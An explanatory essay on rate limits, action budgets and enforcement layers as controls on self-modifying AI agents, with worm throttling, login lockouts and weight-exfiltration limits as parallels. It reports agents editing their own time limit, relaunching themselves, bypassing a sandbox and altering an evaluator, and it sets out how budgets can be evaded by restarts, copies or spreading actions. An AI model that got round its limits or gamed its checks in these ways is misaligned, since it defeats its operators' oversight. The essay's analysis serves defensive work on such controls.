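# Rate limits and action budgets as a control on self-modifying agents

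## What rate limits and budgets can guarantee

A self-modifying agent is an AI system that rewrites the code, prompts and tools through which it acts. Its developers can examine the version they release, but the version that runs a month later may differ in ways they never reviewed. One response is to cap how much the system may do, however it changes. A cap might limit its actions per hour, its spending per day, or the number of changes it makes to its own code. Network engineers have used such caps for decades, and companies that sell access to AI models apply them to their customers. With caps in place, developers can calculate the worst case with simple arithmetic, without a theory of what the agent is trying to do or how it might fail. The calculation depends on five conditions, and self-modification makes each of them harder to meet.

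### Agents and the code around them

*Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a system that performs actions, observes their effects and uses that feedback to adjust what it does next. The agents discussed here are built around a large language model, which on its own only produces text. Ordinary code around the model builds its prompts, reads its answers, calls external tools and repeats the cycle until the task is done. If the model's answer names a deletion tool and a file, for example, the code deletes the file. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls this surrounding layer the scaffold; other authors call it the harness. The paper divides the scaffold into prompts, memory, tools and control logic, and includes safety constraints in the control logic.

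Most agents run on a scaffold that people wrote and people maintain. A self-modifying agent edits its own, in a loop that goes roughly as follows:

1. The agent runs a batch of tasks, say repairs to a software project, and keeps a record of its actions and of the test results.
2. It searches the record for a recurring weakness, such as a tool call that keeps failing because the arguments are malformed.
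3. It writes a patch to its own scaffold, for instance a check that validates the arguments before the call goes out.
4. A verifier, which may consist of unit tests, regression tests and safety checks, tries out the patched version.
5. If the patch passes, the new scaffold replaces the old one. If it fails, the old one stays.
6. The agent runs its next tasks on the adopted version, and also makes its next diagnosis and its next patch with it.

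The last step separates this loop from ordinary software maintenance. Ren and colleagues write the update as Σ′ = I<sub>Σ</sub>(Σ; S), where Σ is the current scaffold, S is the evidence from its runs, Σ′ is the candidate scaffold, and I is the improvement procedure. The subscript on I shows that the procedure is part of the scaffold it edits. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own codebase and tests the results on coding benchmarks, works this way.

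Such systems were rare until recently. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 108 methods by which coding agents change themselves, including 25 from 2025 and 75 from 2026. The collection is curated, so these counts measure research activity and are little evidence of how well the methods work. What the methods change matters more for the design of a cap. Of the 108, 51 change memory, skills, tools or context, 43 change the structure that governs execution, and only 14 mainly retrain the model. The great majority therefore edit the layer that controls which tool calls go out, how often a failed call repeats and when the agent stops. HyperAgents, one of the systems in the catalogue, keeps the code that performs tasks and the code that modifies the system in one editable program, so experience can also change how the system produces later changes. Another,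 RQGM, lets the evaluator change between rounds as well.

### Rates, totals and halts

A rate limit caps the number of actions per unit of time, and its allowance refills as time passes. A budget caps a total and does not refill by itself. A circuit breaker halts all activity when a measured quantity, such as the day's losses or the share of failed requests, crosses a threshold.

Operators can apply these controls to an agent's actions, to its spending and to its code changes. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, give everyday cases of the first two: a purchasing agent that may spend $500, an agent handling a technical incident that may make 20 changes to live systems, a research agent that may make 100 paid calls. For code changes the natural place to count is the adoption step of the loop, with one permit for each patch that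 replaces part of the running scaffold. (An error budget is a relative of this cap that counts only the mistaken changes.)

Rates and totals are often limited together. Under Anthropic's *Rate limits*, the rules for developers who pay to use its Claude models, a customer on the lowest standard tier may send up to 4,000 requests a minute to the newest models and spend up to $500 a month. Once the customer has spent $500, the service refuses all further requests, including automatic retries, until the first of the next month. This makes the limit a spend cap rather than an alert, which would report the spending but let it continue. The cap works as a budget within a month but as a slow rate limit over a year, because it resets monthly. A customer could spend $500 on the last evening of March and another $500 the next morning.

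A rate limit on its own permits unlimited harm, given unlimited time, but it gives people time to notice the fault and step in. A budget limits the worst case to a finite amount of harm, however long the fault goes unnoticed. A circuit breaker can stop an agent early, with most of its allowance unused, but it reacts only to harms that change the quantity it measures, and only after they have begun.

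*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) argues that terminating an agent when it reaches its limit, as an operating system does with a program, may be too late, because the agent may already have incurred large costs or done something irreversible. The paper therefore calls for enforcement that predicts usage and intervenes earlier. This objection applies to limits in general, but it is strongest when the operator has set the limit above what they are willing to lose, or when stopping a job halfway does more damage than never starting it. If the operator has accepted in advance the loss that the limit allows, stopping the agent at the limit fulfills the guarantee.

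### The token bucket and the bound on harm

The standard way to implement a rate limit is the token bucket, which holds at most *b* permits and gains new ones at a steady rate *r*. New permits are discarded when the bucket is full. Each action uses one permit, and if less than one is available, the system delays or refuses the action. The capacity *b* therefore limits the size of a burst, and the refill rate *r* limits the long-run average rate of actions.

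*Token Bucket Rate Limiting*, a chapter in a computer networks textbook, includes an example in which a bucket holds up to four permits, starts full and gains one permit every three milliseconds. If six data packets arrive one millisecond apart, the first five pass. When the sixth arrives, the bucket holds only two-thirds of a permit, which is not enough for that packet to pass.

At most *b* + *rt* actions can pass in any period of length *t*. The bucket holds at most *b* permits at the start of the period, and at most *rt* more are added before the end. Each action uses one permit and cannot pass without one. *Specification of Guaranteed Quality of Service* (Shenker, Partridge and Guerin, 1997), an internet standard, imposes the corresponding requirement on network traffic over all time periods. Because the limit holds over every period, an agent cannot get a larger burst through by choosing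 when to start.

Now suppose that no single action does more harm than *h*. Then the total harm *H* over the period obeys

*H*(*t*) ≤ *h*(*b* + *rt*).

Adding a budget of *B* actions to the rate limit lowers the bound to *h* times the smaller of *B* and *b* + *rt*. If a halt takes effect at time *d* after the trouble starts, the bound stops growing at *h*(*b* + *rd*).

For example, suppose a customer-service agent can issue refunds of up to $50, so *h* is $50. Its bucket holds 20 permits and gains 10 an hour. A faulty patch then makes it refund everyone who writes in. The table shows the most it can lose with the rate limit alone, with the rate limit and a budget of 200 refunds, and with the rate limit and a halt two hours after the fault begins.

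| Time since the fault began | Rate limit only | Rate limit and budget | Rate limit and halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| 1 hour | $1,500 | $1,500 | $1,500 |
| 8 hours | $5,000 | $5,000 | $2,000 |
| 1 week | $85,000 | $10,000 | $2,000 |

The budget makes no difference until hour 18, when the 200 refunds run out. Neither addition reduces the loss in the first minute, because that loss comes entirely from the 20 stored permits. Network engineers limit such bursts by chaining two buckets, a small one that refills quickly and limits the peak rate, and a large one that refills slowly and limits the average. If the refund agent also needed a permit from a bucket that holds two and gains one a minute, it could issue at most 7 refunds in the first five minutes, a loss of $350.

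The derivation doesn't depend on why the refunds were issued, so the bound is the same for a bug, a customer who tricks the model with planted instructions, or a model that works against its operator. The cap also limits useful refunds as much as harmful ones, so a cap tight enough to make the worst case small will slow the agent on a busy day.

### Five conditions

The bound holds only if all of the following are true:

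- The cap counts every harmful action.
- One actor cannot obtain several budgets.
- Harm per action has a known ceiling.
- Harms add up and do not multiply.
- The agent cannot change the counter or the limit.

An agent usually has many routes to the outside world, and a cap on one does not limit the others. Zhu and Wang put a gateway in front of every protected effect, and their proofs assume that nothing reaches the effect by another path, a property that security engineers call complete mediation. Even a well-placed limit can count the wrong unit. Anthropic's default limit on input tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads, excludes text cached from earlier requests. A customer with a limit of two million tokens a minute and 80% of the input cached can therefore process ten million a minute. That exemption is sensible for a company selling computing capacity, but in a cap on harm,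 one of the same size would make the real bound five times the stated one.

Self-modification can open such gaps even when the agent isn't trying to evade the limit. An agent that writes its own tools may write one that deletes 500 files in a loop, and a counter placed at the tool call will record one action. Zhou and colleagues describe Live-SWE-agent as building and revising its tools during a task, so what a single call can do may change from one call to the next. A counter at the point of effect avoids this problem because the file system receives 500 deletions however the agent packages them.

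If *N* senders each have a bucket of capacity *b* and rate *r*, their combined traffic can reach *N* times both figures, and the bound on harm grows by the same factor. This is a concern when agents hand work to sub-agents. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) requires the sub-agents' budgets to sum to no more than the parent's. *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) adds the parent's own spending to that sum and proves by induction that if every parent obeys the rule, the whole tree of agents stays within the root's budget, however often they retry.

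Dividing a budget correctly among workers at the start does not guarantee that they will stay within it. Zhu and Wang describe a grant of two payments, one each for workers A and B. B makes its payment. A sends a payment request, but the reply gets lost on the network. The controller waits, declares A dead and returns A's apparently unused unit to the pool. B spends it, and then A's original payment goes through. That makes three payments on a grant of two, although each step of the accounting looked reasonable at the time. Zhu and Wang propose keeping a unit charged until authenticated evidence establishes what happened to the payment, no matter how much time has passed.

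Each version a self-modifying agent adopts is technically a new program. If the count is kept in the running process's memory or tied to a session, restarting on the new version resets it to zero, so every self-edit refills the budget. Search methods that keep an archive of variants and run several at once raise *N* directly. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) has a delegation rule under which everything a parent has already consumed counts against its sub-agent's budget. Applying the rule to successors as well would tie the count to the whole lineage.

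The refund agent's *h* was easy to set because a payment service can reject anything above $50. A command line has no such limit, since one command may delete a file or a whole disk. Shenker and colleagues solved the same problem in networking by fixing a maximum packet size, so that any larger packet fails the test. For agents, even the number of tokens an action will use can be hard to know in advance. In one of Ye and Tan's trials, a runaway agent had a budget of 40,000 tokens, and the system stopped it after it had used 56,000. They present this as evidence that enforcement works, but the agent exceeded its limit by 40%. The likely reason is a problem that Zhu and Wang point out: the monitor checks between actions, so a single call can exceed the budget before anyone knows how many tokens it will use. Reservation prevents this by setting aside the most an action could use before it starts,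 provided that such a maximum exists.

Muruaga assigns each resource a damage score between 0 and 1 at deployment and charges it before each action. These scores describe the tools as they were at deployment, but a self-modifying agent may rewrite a tool the next day. Code changes are even harder to score. A refund is finished once the money has moved, but a patch affects every later action that runs the patched code, so a cap of five patches a day doesn't limit how much those patches can change.

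Adding up harms one by one also assumes that they do not interact. Muruaga's standard counterexample is an agent that may read confidential documents and may send external email. Each action is harmless alone, but a budget of two actions is enough to leak the documents. His system keeps a list of forbidden combinations and checks each request against what the agent has already done. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks that hide instructions in the material an agent reads, it cut the success rate of data theft from between 75 and 100% to zero in all four test domains, while the agents' usefulness fell by 8.6 and 13.9 percentage points in the two settings he tried. The system protects only against combinations on the list. Harm can also grow as it spreads. OWASP (2025), a foundation that ranks software security risks, includes cascading failures in its top ten for agents, with false signals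 passing through automated pipelines "with escalating impact".

A self-modifying agent's actions can affect its own later behavior. Zhou and colleagues report that defective skills, the stored procedures an agent reuses, can shape the skills it writes later, so deleting the original leaves its contaminated descendants in place. If each bad edit raises the harm of every later action by 10%, twenty such edits multiply the harm per action by 6.7, and fifty multiply it by 117. A cap on edits still bounds the harm in this case, but the bound rises exponentially with the cap rather than linearly, as it does in the simple formula.

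The remaining condition is that the limit must be enforced from outside everything the improvement loop can rewrite. This requires an enforcement layer, software beyond the agent's reach that counts its actions and refuses those over the limit. The agent can ignore a cap written into its prompt and edit one written into its scaffold. A loop that searches its records for obstacles to success will find a limit in the scaffold among them, and a patch that removes it may well raise the test score. Muruaga puts the decision outside the model. The infrastructure sets ceilings at the start of a session, and the agent cannot renegotiate them. Zhu and Wang likewise let the agent propose work but give it no power to create, settle or refund credit.

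Separate software is not sufficient if the agent can control it. Anthropic's customers can set their own spending limits below their tier's cap, and they can raise or remove those limits from a web console. An agent with access to the account could do the same. The tier's cap can also rise, because customers advance to higher tiers automatically based on their usage history and account standing. The next tier up doubles the monthly cap to $1,000, so an agent that spends steadily on an account in good standing may get a higher limit without changing any settings.

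## The AI Scientist: an agent that edited its own time limit

The AI Scientist, a system that automates machine learning research, is a well-known early example of an agent changing its own limit. The Japanese company Sakana AI and its academic partners released it in August 2024. *The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) describes how the system proposes an idea, runs experiments to test it, writes up the results as a paper and reviews the paper, all for less than $15. When *Nature* published an account of the work, Sakana AI recalled that a later version had written a paper that passed human peer review.

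The system starts each project from a template, a short human-written program that already runs a simple experiment, such as training a small language model on Shakespeare. It changes this program through Aider, an open-source coding assistant built on a language model. After each change, the scaffold runs the new version. If the run crashes or takes too long, the scaffold passes the error back to Aider, which edits the code and tries again, up to four times.

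The AI Scientist is a self-modifying agent only in a loose sense, because it rewrote its experiments but not the scaffold that ran them. But the experiments were the part of the system that used the processor and the disk, and at least one limit on that use seems to have been in their code.

### The three edits

In one run, the agent added a command to the experiment file that launched the same file again. Each copy launched another, and processes accumulated until someone stepped in. In another run, it changed the code to save a checkpoint (a copy of the model being trained) after every update step, which took up nearly a terabyte. When experiments exceeded their time limit in other runs, the agent lengthened the limit in the code instead of making the experiments faster. *AI Finds A Way*, a 2026 collection of anecdotes about surprising AI behavior, reproduces one of these edits, which raised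 the limit from two hours to four.

A few lines in the experiment file appear to have set that limit by comparing the elapsed time with a maximum. The scaffold had asked Aider to edit this file, and the instructions Sakana AI later released contain no rule against changing a timer. In the released code, the timer is in the scaffold, which Aider does not edit.

The other two edits left the time limit unchanged but used resources it didn't count. The limit doesn't cap disk space, so a script that saves a 100-megabyte checkpoint every second could write 720 gigabytes in two hours. The relaunching script shows how one actor can get several budgets. A timer inside the file restarts with each copy, so ten copies have 20 hours of computing between them. Moving the timer to the scaffold helps only if it stops the original process and every copy, since copies may keep running after the original stops.

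Lu and colleagues blame "minimal direct sandboxing", meaning that little separated the generated code from the rest of the computer. They recommend running the system in a container, an isolated environment with its own files, and restricting its storage and internet access. Sakana AI also proposed sandboxing in its announcement. The developers recall in *AI Finds A Way* that the code ran in "a controlled sandbox" at the time, which is hard to reconcile with the 2024 paper, whose description fits the events better.

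### Koppel's objection

The story spread online as a case of an AI going rogue. Jimmy Koppel, who had examined the AI Scientist in detail, thought its developers gave it too much credit. Aider shows a language model an error and asks for a fix, so he argued that the natural answer to a timeout error is "Certainly, I'll remove the timeout". Scott Alexander quotes Koppel in Astral Codex Ten's *Sakana, Strawberry, and Scary AI* and agrees that the system wasn't really "trying" to get "more resources". He adds that its programmers had made no effort to stop it from modifying its own code.

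Another episode in the paper supports Koppel. Lu and colleagues forgot to create a results folder in one of their templates, and in every run that produced a paper, the system caught the resulting error and fixed it. They count this among the benefits of having few guardrails. The longer time limit may have come from the same routine, in which a run fails, the scaffold returns the error, and Aider changes the code to make the error go away. Raising a limit also means changing only one number, while speeding up an experiment may mean redesigning it. Koppel is probably right that the edit is poor evidence of a drive to acquire resources.

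Whatever the agent's motive, a time limit it can edit does not bound the harm it can do, because an agent that can extend the limit from two hours to four can also extend it to eight. If Koppel's explanation is right, any agent told to fix errors may edit a limit that reports each violation as an error. That would make the failure more common than if only agents seeking unusual amounts of computing power edited their timers.

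An agent's motive affects what happens after the operators move the timer out of its reach. An agent that is only trying to clear error messages will probably shorten its experiment or give up. One that is seeking more computing time may look for another route, such as a second process or a different account. In *AI Finds A Way*, the AI Scientist's developers say they found these attempts easy to spot and patch, but doubt that the same would hold for a more devious agent.

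Telling the agent to leave a limit alone is the simplest remedy, but an earlier experiment gives little reason to rely on it. In *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 produce 10,000 rewrites of a program whose job was to improve programs, including itself. The new code bypassed a sandbox in 0.42% of them. With a "do not change" warning beside the setting, the rate was 0.46%, a difference well within chance. If each edit carried an independent 0.42% risk, an agent would have an even chance of at least one bypass after 165 edits.

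Selection can then spread the change. When Zelikman and colleagues did not strictly enforce budgets, most of the early programs stayed within them, but those that didn't scored better, so the improver favored them. GPT-4 is long out of date, and newer models may follow a warning more reliably, but the selection effect needs only an occasional violation and a test that rewards it.

### Putting the limit out of reach

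The limit therefore has to be outside the code that the agent can edit. Putting it in a separate file is weak protection, because a program usually runs with the permissions of the account that launched it. Without a sandbox, an experiment could open the scaffold's own file and change the timer there. Sharing memory with the enforcement code is also risky. In *AI Finds A Way*, the Google DeepMind researcher Alex Novikov describes a case from FunSearch, in which a language model writes programs and an automatic evaluator scores them. One program located the correct answer in the evaluator's memory and changed it to make the test easier.

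Stronger separation puts the limit under the control of another system or an outside company. An operating system can enforce a disk quota on a container, and an outside company can refuse to process further payments, which is how the spend cap on the agent Hope worked. Statistical Gödel Machines also protect the verifier, since an agent that can rewrite its verifier can get any patch approved. Human programmers can also break a limit by editing the code, as Knight Capital's did when they moved the counter that one of its trading programs relied on.

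### Agent libOS

Newer designs build this separation into the software that runs the agent. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) treats each agent as a process, much as an operating system treats a running program. The agent can write new tools, load stored skills, start child processes and save copies of its state. Zhang's principle is that these changes may alter what a process can request, but not what it is authorized to affect.

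Whenever a process requests an operation, the runtime, the layer of software between the agent and the computer, checks that all of the following hold:

- The process is still active.
- It has a permission that covers this resource and this kind of operation.
- The operation falls within any ceiling set for the current task.
- A fixed policy or a human approves it.
- Enough budget remains.
- The request goes through one of the runtime's defined operations.

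None of these can stand in for another. In particular, a budget never authorizes the actions it counts. An agent with 100 tool calls left but no permission to delete files cannot delete even one. An operator may be tempted to treat a small allowance as harmless and grant it broadly, but even one use can be too many if the action is irreversible.

The runtime makes these checks where an operation accesses a resource, so they also apply to tools the agent wrote itself. These tools can reach the runtime only through system calls, which are requests in a fixed format, and the runtime counts each call.

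Child processes get no fresh allowance, because the runtime charges every use to the process responsible and to all its ancestors. Suppose a root process has a budget of 100 calls and starts three children with limits of 50 each. The first child makes 50 calls and the second makes 40. The root's count now stands at 90, so the third child can make only 10 calls, even though its own limit is 50. In general, if *u<sub>i</sub>* is what process *i* uses and *B* is the root's budget, then

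Σ *u<sub>i</sub>* ≤ *B*,

where the sum runs over the whole tree, however many processes it contains. Unlike Ye and Tan's rule, this one gives the bound even when the children's limits add up to more than the root has.

An agent might also get around a budget by saving a copy of its state while its allowance is full, using it up, and then starting a new process from the copy. In Agent libOS, the new process's budget has to come out of what its current parent has left. The runtime also drops permissions that have expired or been revoked since the save.

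The runtime can also reserve part of a budget before an operation begins. For each call to a language model, it reserves one call and the largest permitted number of tokens. If it can establish that an operation never began, it returns the reserved amount. If the outcome is unclear and no better measurement is available, it counts the full reservation as used. This can happen when the system crashes while waiting for a reply. Zhang notes that call and token counts do not track money or the provider's bill, so they cannot replace a spend cap.

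This design would have handled The AI Scientist's time-limit edit better than its checkpoint edit. The runtime can limit the running time of the programs it launches, and changing a number in the experiment file would not have altered that limit. The runtime also counts bytes written through its own file operations, but that count would not include checkpoints, because a training script is an ordinary Python program that writes directly to the disk. Limiting those writes would still require a disk quota or a container.

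Zhang tested the system on 33 scripted tasks, some of which attempted forbidden actions by loading skills, generating tools or starting child processes. He ran the same scripts on three simpler designs and on versions of Agent libOS with one protection removed. The table's second column gives unauthorized effects as a share of all effects that took place, and the third gives wrongful refusals as a share of the permitted effects attempted.

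| Design | Unauthorized effects | Wrongful refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Agent libOS | 0 of 119 | 0 of 119 |
| Direct tool calls | 20 of 29 | 0 of 9 |
| Confirmation before tool calls | 20 of 64 | 0 of 44 |
| Blocking by category of tool | 20 of 29 | 15 of 24 |
| Agent libOS without approval at the resource | 0 of 118 | 0 of 118 |
| Agent libOS without isolated namespaces | 2 of 121 | 0 of 119 |
| Agent libOS without reduced permissions for forked processes | 1 of 120 | 0 of 119 |

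The last row is the most relevant to self-modification. A forbidden action got through when a forked process, which starts as a copy of another, did not have its permissions reduced. But none of the comparisons removes the budget accounting, so they provide little evidence of how much it contributes. Zhang deliberately made the three simpler designs crude, and he warns that the results describe these scripts and do not estimate the risk in open use.

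He also ran 12 trials with a real language model, three on each of four kinds of task. In one kind, the agent had to issue exactly one partial refund through a customer website while ignoring a planted instruction. All 12 trials met the criteria for both safety and usefulness. This result is encouraging, but the sample is small and covers only one model configuration.

Zhang acknowledges that a planted instruction can still change the agent's plans, use up its budget or lead it to do something harmful that its permissions allow. Zhang also notes that the runtime is an ordinary Python program and does not provide the isolation of an operating system's kernel. If the operator lets the agent use a command line, the programs it launches can use all of the host account's permissions, outside the runtime's checks. Anyone with direct access to the runtime's database can alter its records, so an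 agent with an unrestricted command line on the same account might be able to alter the counter. For stronger isolation, Zhang recommends running the programs an agent launches in containers or small virtual machines, or moving them behind a remote service.

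## Password guesses, computer worms and stolen model weights

An agent can't change a limit that is out of its reach, but the limit prevents harm only if the harm takes more actions than the limit allows. Computer security has long relied on this principle. Services cap password guesses, networks cap the number of unfamiliar machines a computer may contact, and at least one AI company caps the data that may leave the systems holding its models. These caps can be effective because a single guess, contact or megabyte is of little use to an attacker.

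### Password guesses

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes login rules for federal agencies. The current version, *Digital Identity Guidelines* (SP 800-63B, 2025), includes a chapter called *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, which allows a service to accept at most 100 consecutive failed attempts to log in to one account with the same authenticator, such as a password or a phone app that produces codes. At the limit, the service must disable the authenticator, and the user has to register it again. NIST calls this rate limiting, but it is a budget because the allowance doesn't refill as time passes.

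A random six-digit code has a million possible values, so 100 guesses have a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding it. NIST chose a limit of 100 to balance that risk against the trouble of recovering a locked account, and agencies may set a lower one.

The calculation works because every guess has the same small chance of success. When people choose their own passwords, some are more common than others, and an attacker will try those first. NIST therefore requires services to reject passwords on a list of common, expected or compromised ones. The list only has to cover what an attacker would probably try before reaching the limit, and NIST sees little extra benefit in a much longer one.

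For fingerprint and face recognition, NIST allows a false match rate of up to one in 10,000, a hundred times the chance of guessing a six-digit code. To compensate, it combines a rate limit with a budget. After five failures in a row, the system must wait at least 30 seconds before each further attempt, and after 50 it must turn the biometric check off. Both failure limits double if the system can detect fakes such as masks. If the attempts were independent, 50 of them would let an impostor in about 0.5% of the time.

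Resets can weaken a budget like this. When a service sends codes to a user's phone, NIST forbids it to restart the count with each new code, since an attacker could otherwise request a new code after every 99 failures. But a successful login should reset the count. If the account's owner logs in every day, the budget becomes a daily rate limit, and an attacker who makes 99 wrong guesses between logins gets about 36,000 guesses a year and a 3.5% chance of success.

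The limit also lets an attacker lock the owner out by submitting 100 wrong guesses. And it doesn't stop a thief who has copied the password file from testing unlimited guesses on their own computer. Because the service can't limit those guesses, NIST requires it to store passwords in a scrambled form that makes each guess slow to test.

Even when every guess goes through the service, an attacker can spread guesses over many accounts. Suppose a service uses six-digit codes to protect a million accounts, and an attacker makes one guess at each. The expected number of break-ins is one, and the chance of at least one is 63%. Each account records at most one failed guess, which looks like a typing mistake. With 99 guesses per account, the attacker could expect to enter about 99 accounts without triggering a lockout.

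Each account holder is still as safe as NIST intended, with a risk of no more than one in 10,000. The total is unbounded because the service counts failures by target, and the attacker can always move on to another target. *Rate Limiting*, a web page on login security, recommends adding limits by internet address, network, location and device. Those limits work only if the service can recognize one attacker behind many addresses, and identifying agents reliably is a similar problem. The choice of what to count matters even with a single agent. If an operator allows a support agent one refund per customer, a faulty agent with a million customers could issue a million refunds.

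### The virus throttle

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine without anyone's help. In January 2003, the Slammer worm infected an estimated 75,000 machines in 30 minutes, far faster than anyone could write and distribute a fix.

Matthew Williamson of HP Labs had proposed a way to slow such worms the year before. Williamson (2002) observed in *Throttling Viruses* that an infected machine tries to connect to as many different machines as it can, as fast as it can. A healthy machine makes fewer connections, many of them to machines it has contacted recently. He proposed limiting only the rate of connections to new machines. The limit applies to outgoing traffic, so it protects other computers from an infected one but does not protect the computer itself.

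Twycross and Williamson (2003), in *Implementing and testing a virus throttle*, describe a working version for Linux. It handles each request to open a connection as follows:

1. The throttle compares the destination with a list of up to five recent contacts. If the destination is on the list, the request goes out at once.
2. If the destination is new and the list has a free place, the throttle adds it and sends the request.
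3. If the list is full, the request joins a delay queue.
4. Once a second, the throttle sends the oldest request in the queue, along with any others to the same destination. That destination replaces the oldest one on the list.
5. If the queue is empty and the list is full, the throttle removes the oldest destination, which frees a place for one new contact.
6. If the queue reaches 100 requests, the throttle blocks all further connections.

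Once the list is full, the first five steps work much like a token bucket that holds one permit and gains one a second, except that repeat contacts use no permits. The last step is a circuit breaker. The throttle delays requests instead of refusing them because some will be legitimate, and a user may not notice a wait of a second or two. A queue of 100 almost certainly means something is wrong. In normal use, Twycross and Williamson rarely saw the queue grow beyond a handful of requests.

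If a program tries to contact *v* new machines a second and the throttle lets one through each second, the queue grows by *v* − 1 requests a second, so it should reach 100 after about 100/(*v* − 1) seconds. The table compares this estimate with the average times that Twycross and Williamson measured for two real worms, Nimda and Slammer, and for a harmless test worm with an adjustable speed.

| Program | New contacts attempted per second | Estimated seconds to halt | Measured seconds to halt | Contacts let through |
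|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test worm | 20 | 5.26 | 5.44 | 5 |
| Test worm | 60 | 1.69 | 1.37 | 1 |
| Test worm | 100 | 1.01 | 0.91 | 1 |
| Nimda | 120 | 0.84 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Test worm | 200 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Slammer | 850 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0 |

The estimate fits the slower settings well, but the fastest programs hit the limit sooner than it predicts, perhaps because they sent their requests in bursts. Nimda's speed is uncertain. Twycross and Williamson list it as 120 contacts a second in their results but as about 200 in their text, while *Technological networks and the spread of computer viruses* (Balthrop, Forrest and colleagues, 2004) puts it at around 400. At 400 contacts a second, the estimate would be 0.25 seconds, which matches the measurement.

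The Slammer result required a separate version of the throttle. The original monitored requests in TCP, the protocol that web browsers used. Slammer spread through another protocol, UDP, so the original would have let all of Slammer's packets through uncounted.

The share of machines with throttles mattered just as much. Twycross and Williamson released the Nimda worm on an isolated network of 16 vulnerable machines, 10 times for each level of protection. Without throttles, Nimda infected all the machines in just over 20 minutes. Throttles on a quarter or half of the machines did not slow it, because the unprotected machines could still infect every other machine. With throttles on three-quarters, Nimda reached only about half the network in the same time and had not reached all of it after 70 minutes. With throttles on every machine, it did not spread. Its traffic fell more steadily as throttles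 were added to each further quarter of the machines, by about a quarter, more than half, about 90% and 100% of the original level.

There is less evidence on how the throttle affects normal use, but it is encouraging. HP researchers who installed it reported no loss of performance, and early results from a larger trial were similar. Twycross and Williamson also ran recorded traffic from HP's internal network through a simulator, which passed most of it without delay and flagged none of it as a worm. These results come from office computers in 2003, however, and many web pages now load content from 20 unfamiliar servers. The throttle could delay the last request on such a page by 19 seconds. An AI agent that constantly searches the web might look even more like a worm.

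### Why slow worms pass

The same estimate shows which worms escape. At one new contact a second the queue never grows, so the circuit breaker never trips, and the worm can contact 86,400 new machines a day. Each machine it infects then has an allowance of its own. Suppose that a fraction *p* of the addresses it tries belong to vulnerable machines. In the early stages of an outbreak, the number of infected machines after *t* seconds is roughly

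*I*(*t*) = *I*<sub>0</sub>e<sup>*pvt*</sup>,

where *I*<sub>0</sub> is the number infected at the start. If one address in 10,000 is vulnerable, an unthrottled worm that makes 400 contacts a second doubles its reach about every 17 seconds. At one contact a second, it still doubles about every two hours.

The throttle slows an outbreak, but its growth remains exponential. Balthrop and colleagues calculate that a limit of one new contact a second would slow Nimda by a factor of 400, from a day to over a year. That would leave plenty of time to patch the vulnerable machines. They present this delay as the main benefit, since throttling alone does not eliminate an infection. They also point out that throttling works only if a worm's traffic differs markedly from normal traffic. A worm can remove that difference by slowing down, but it then loses the speed that made worms like Slammer so hard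 to contain.

Balthrop and colleagues suggest using rate limits against any attack or cascading failure that moves faster than people can respond. This could include a self-modifying agent spreading a faulty patch to its copies. Limiting how many copies adopt the patch each hour would give the operators time to notice the fault, if the limit covers the whole group. If each newly patched copy could update others at the same rate, the fault would spread exponentially, as a throttled worm does.

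Twycross and Williamson built the throttle into the operating system, where a worm that gained full control of the computer could switch it off. Their design can instead run on a gateway, a separate machine that the traffic passes through, which keeps a separate list and queue for each computer behind it.

### Stolen model weights

The weights of an AI model are the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who steals them can run the model without its developer's safeguards. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it introduced a stricter set of protections called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. Anthropic listed "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" among its more than 100 security controls. The bandwidth controls restrict how fast data can leave the computing environments that hold the weights.

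These controls rely on the size of the weights. At 10 gigabytes a day, a terabyte takes 100 days to copy out. A thief who goes faster will cause an unusual rise in traffic, which security systems can detect and block. Anthropic hoped to lower the limits over time until a theft would be very hard to finish before someone noticed, even if the attacker had already broken into much of its network. In its fuller report on ASL-3, Anthropic adds that the work forced it to map how data leaves its systems, and that it may eventually need to cut the weights off from outside networks. The report gives no figure for the limit, and it excludes nation-state attackers and sophisticated insiders from the threats that ASL-3 is meant to stop.

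The longer a theft takes, the more chances defenders have to catch it. If they have a 5% chance of noticing it each day, a one-day theft goes unnoticed 95% of the time, a 10-day theft 60% of the time, and a 100-day theft less than 1% of the time. Stopping the transfer late is still worthwhile, because part of a model is probably worth far less than the whole. But if nobody notices, the 100-day theft still succeeds despite the rate limit. A fixed budget would prevent that, but a company that serves customers every day can't put a permanent cap on the total data its servers send.

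Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, distinguish thefts by their speed. A very fast theft ends before anyone can intervene, one that lasts days or weeks gives a response team time to act, and one that lasts months or years may deliver a model that is no longer worth having. In their example of a fast theft, 10,000 servers each leak a ten-thousandth of the weights, which is 100 megabytes per server for a one-terabyte model. If each server had its own allowance of 10 gigabytes a day, the whole model could be stolen within 15 minutes. The attacker would be spreading the theft over servers as a password guesser spreads guesses over accounts, so the limit has to apply to the total data leaving the datacenter.

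An attacker who controls a server could also hide the weights in the company's answers to customers, by altering the wording so that it encodes a piece of the weights. To prevent this, Rinberg and colleagues propose that a separate, trusted system recompute the answers. A language model picks each word using random numbers, so a system that knows the model, the prompt and the random seed can work out which words it should have picked. Small differences between computers still allow some variation in the answers, and an attacker can hide data in that variation.

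In tests on an open model with 30 billion parameters, the method cut the share of traffic that could carry hidden data to less than 0.5%. If a company sends out a terabyte a day, stealing a one-terabyte model would then take more than 200 days instead of about one. Because the method reduces how much of the traffic an attacker can use, the company can slow a theft without lowering its bandwidth cap or sending less to its customers.

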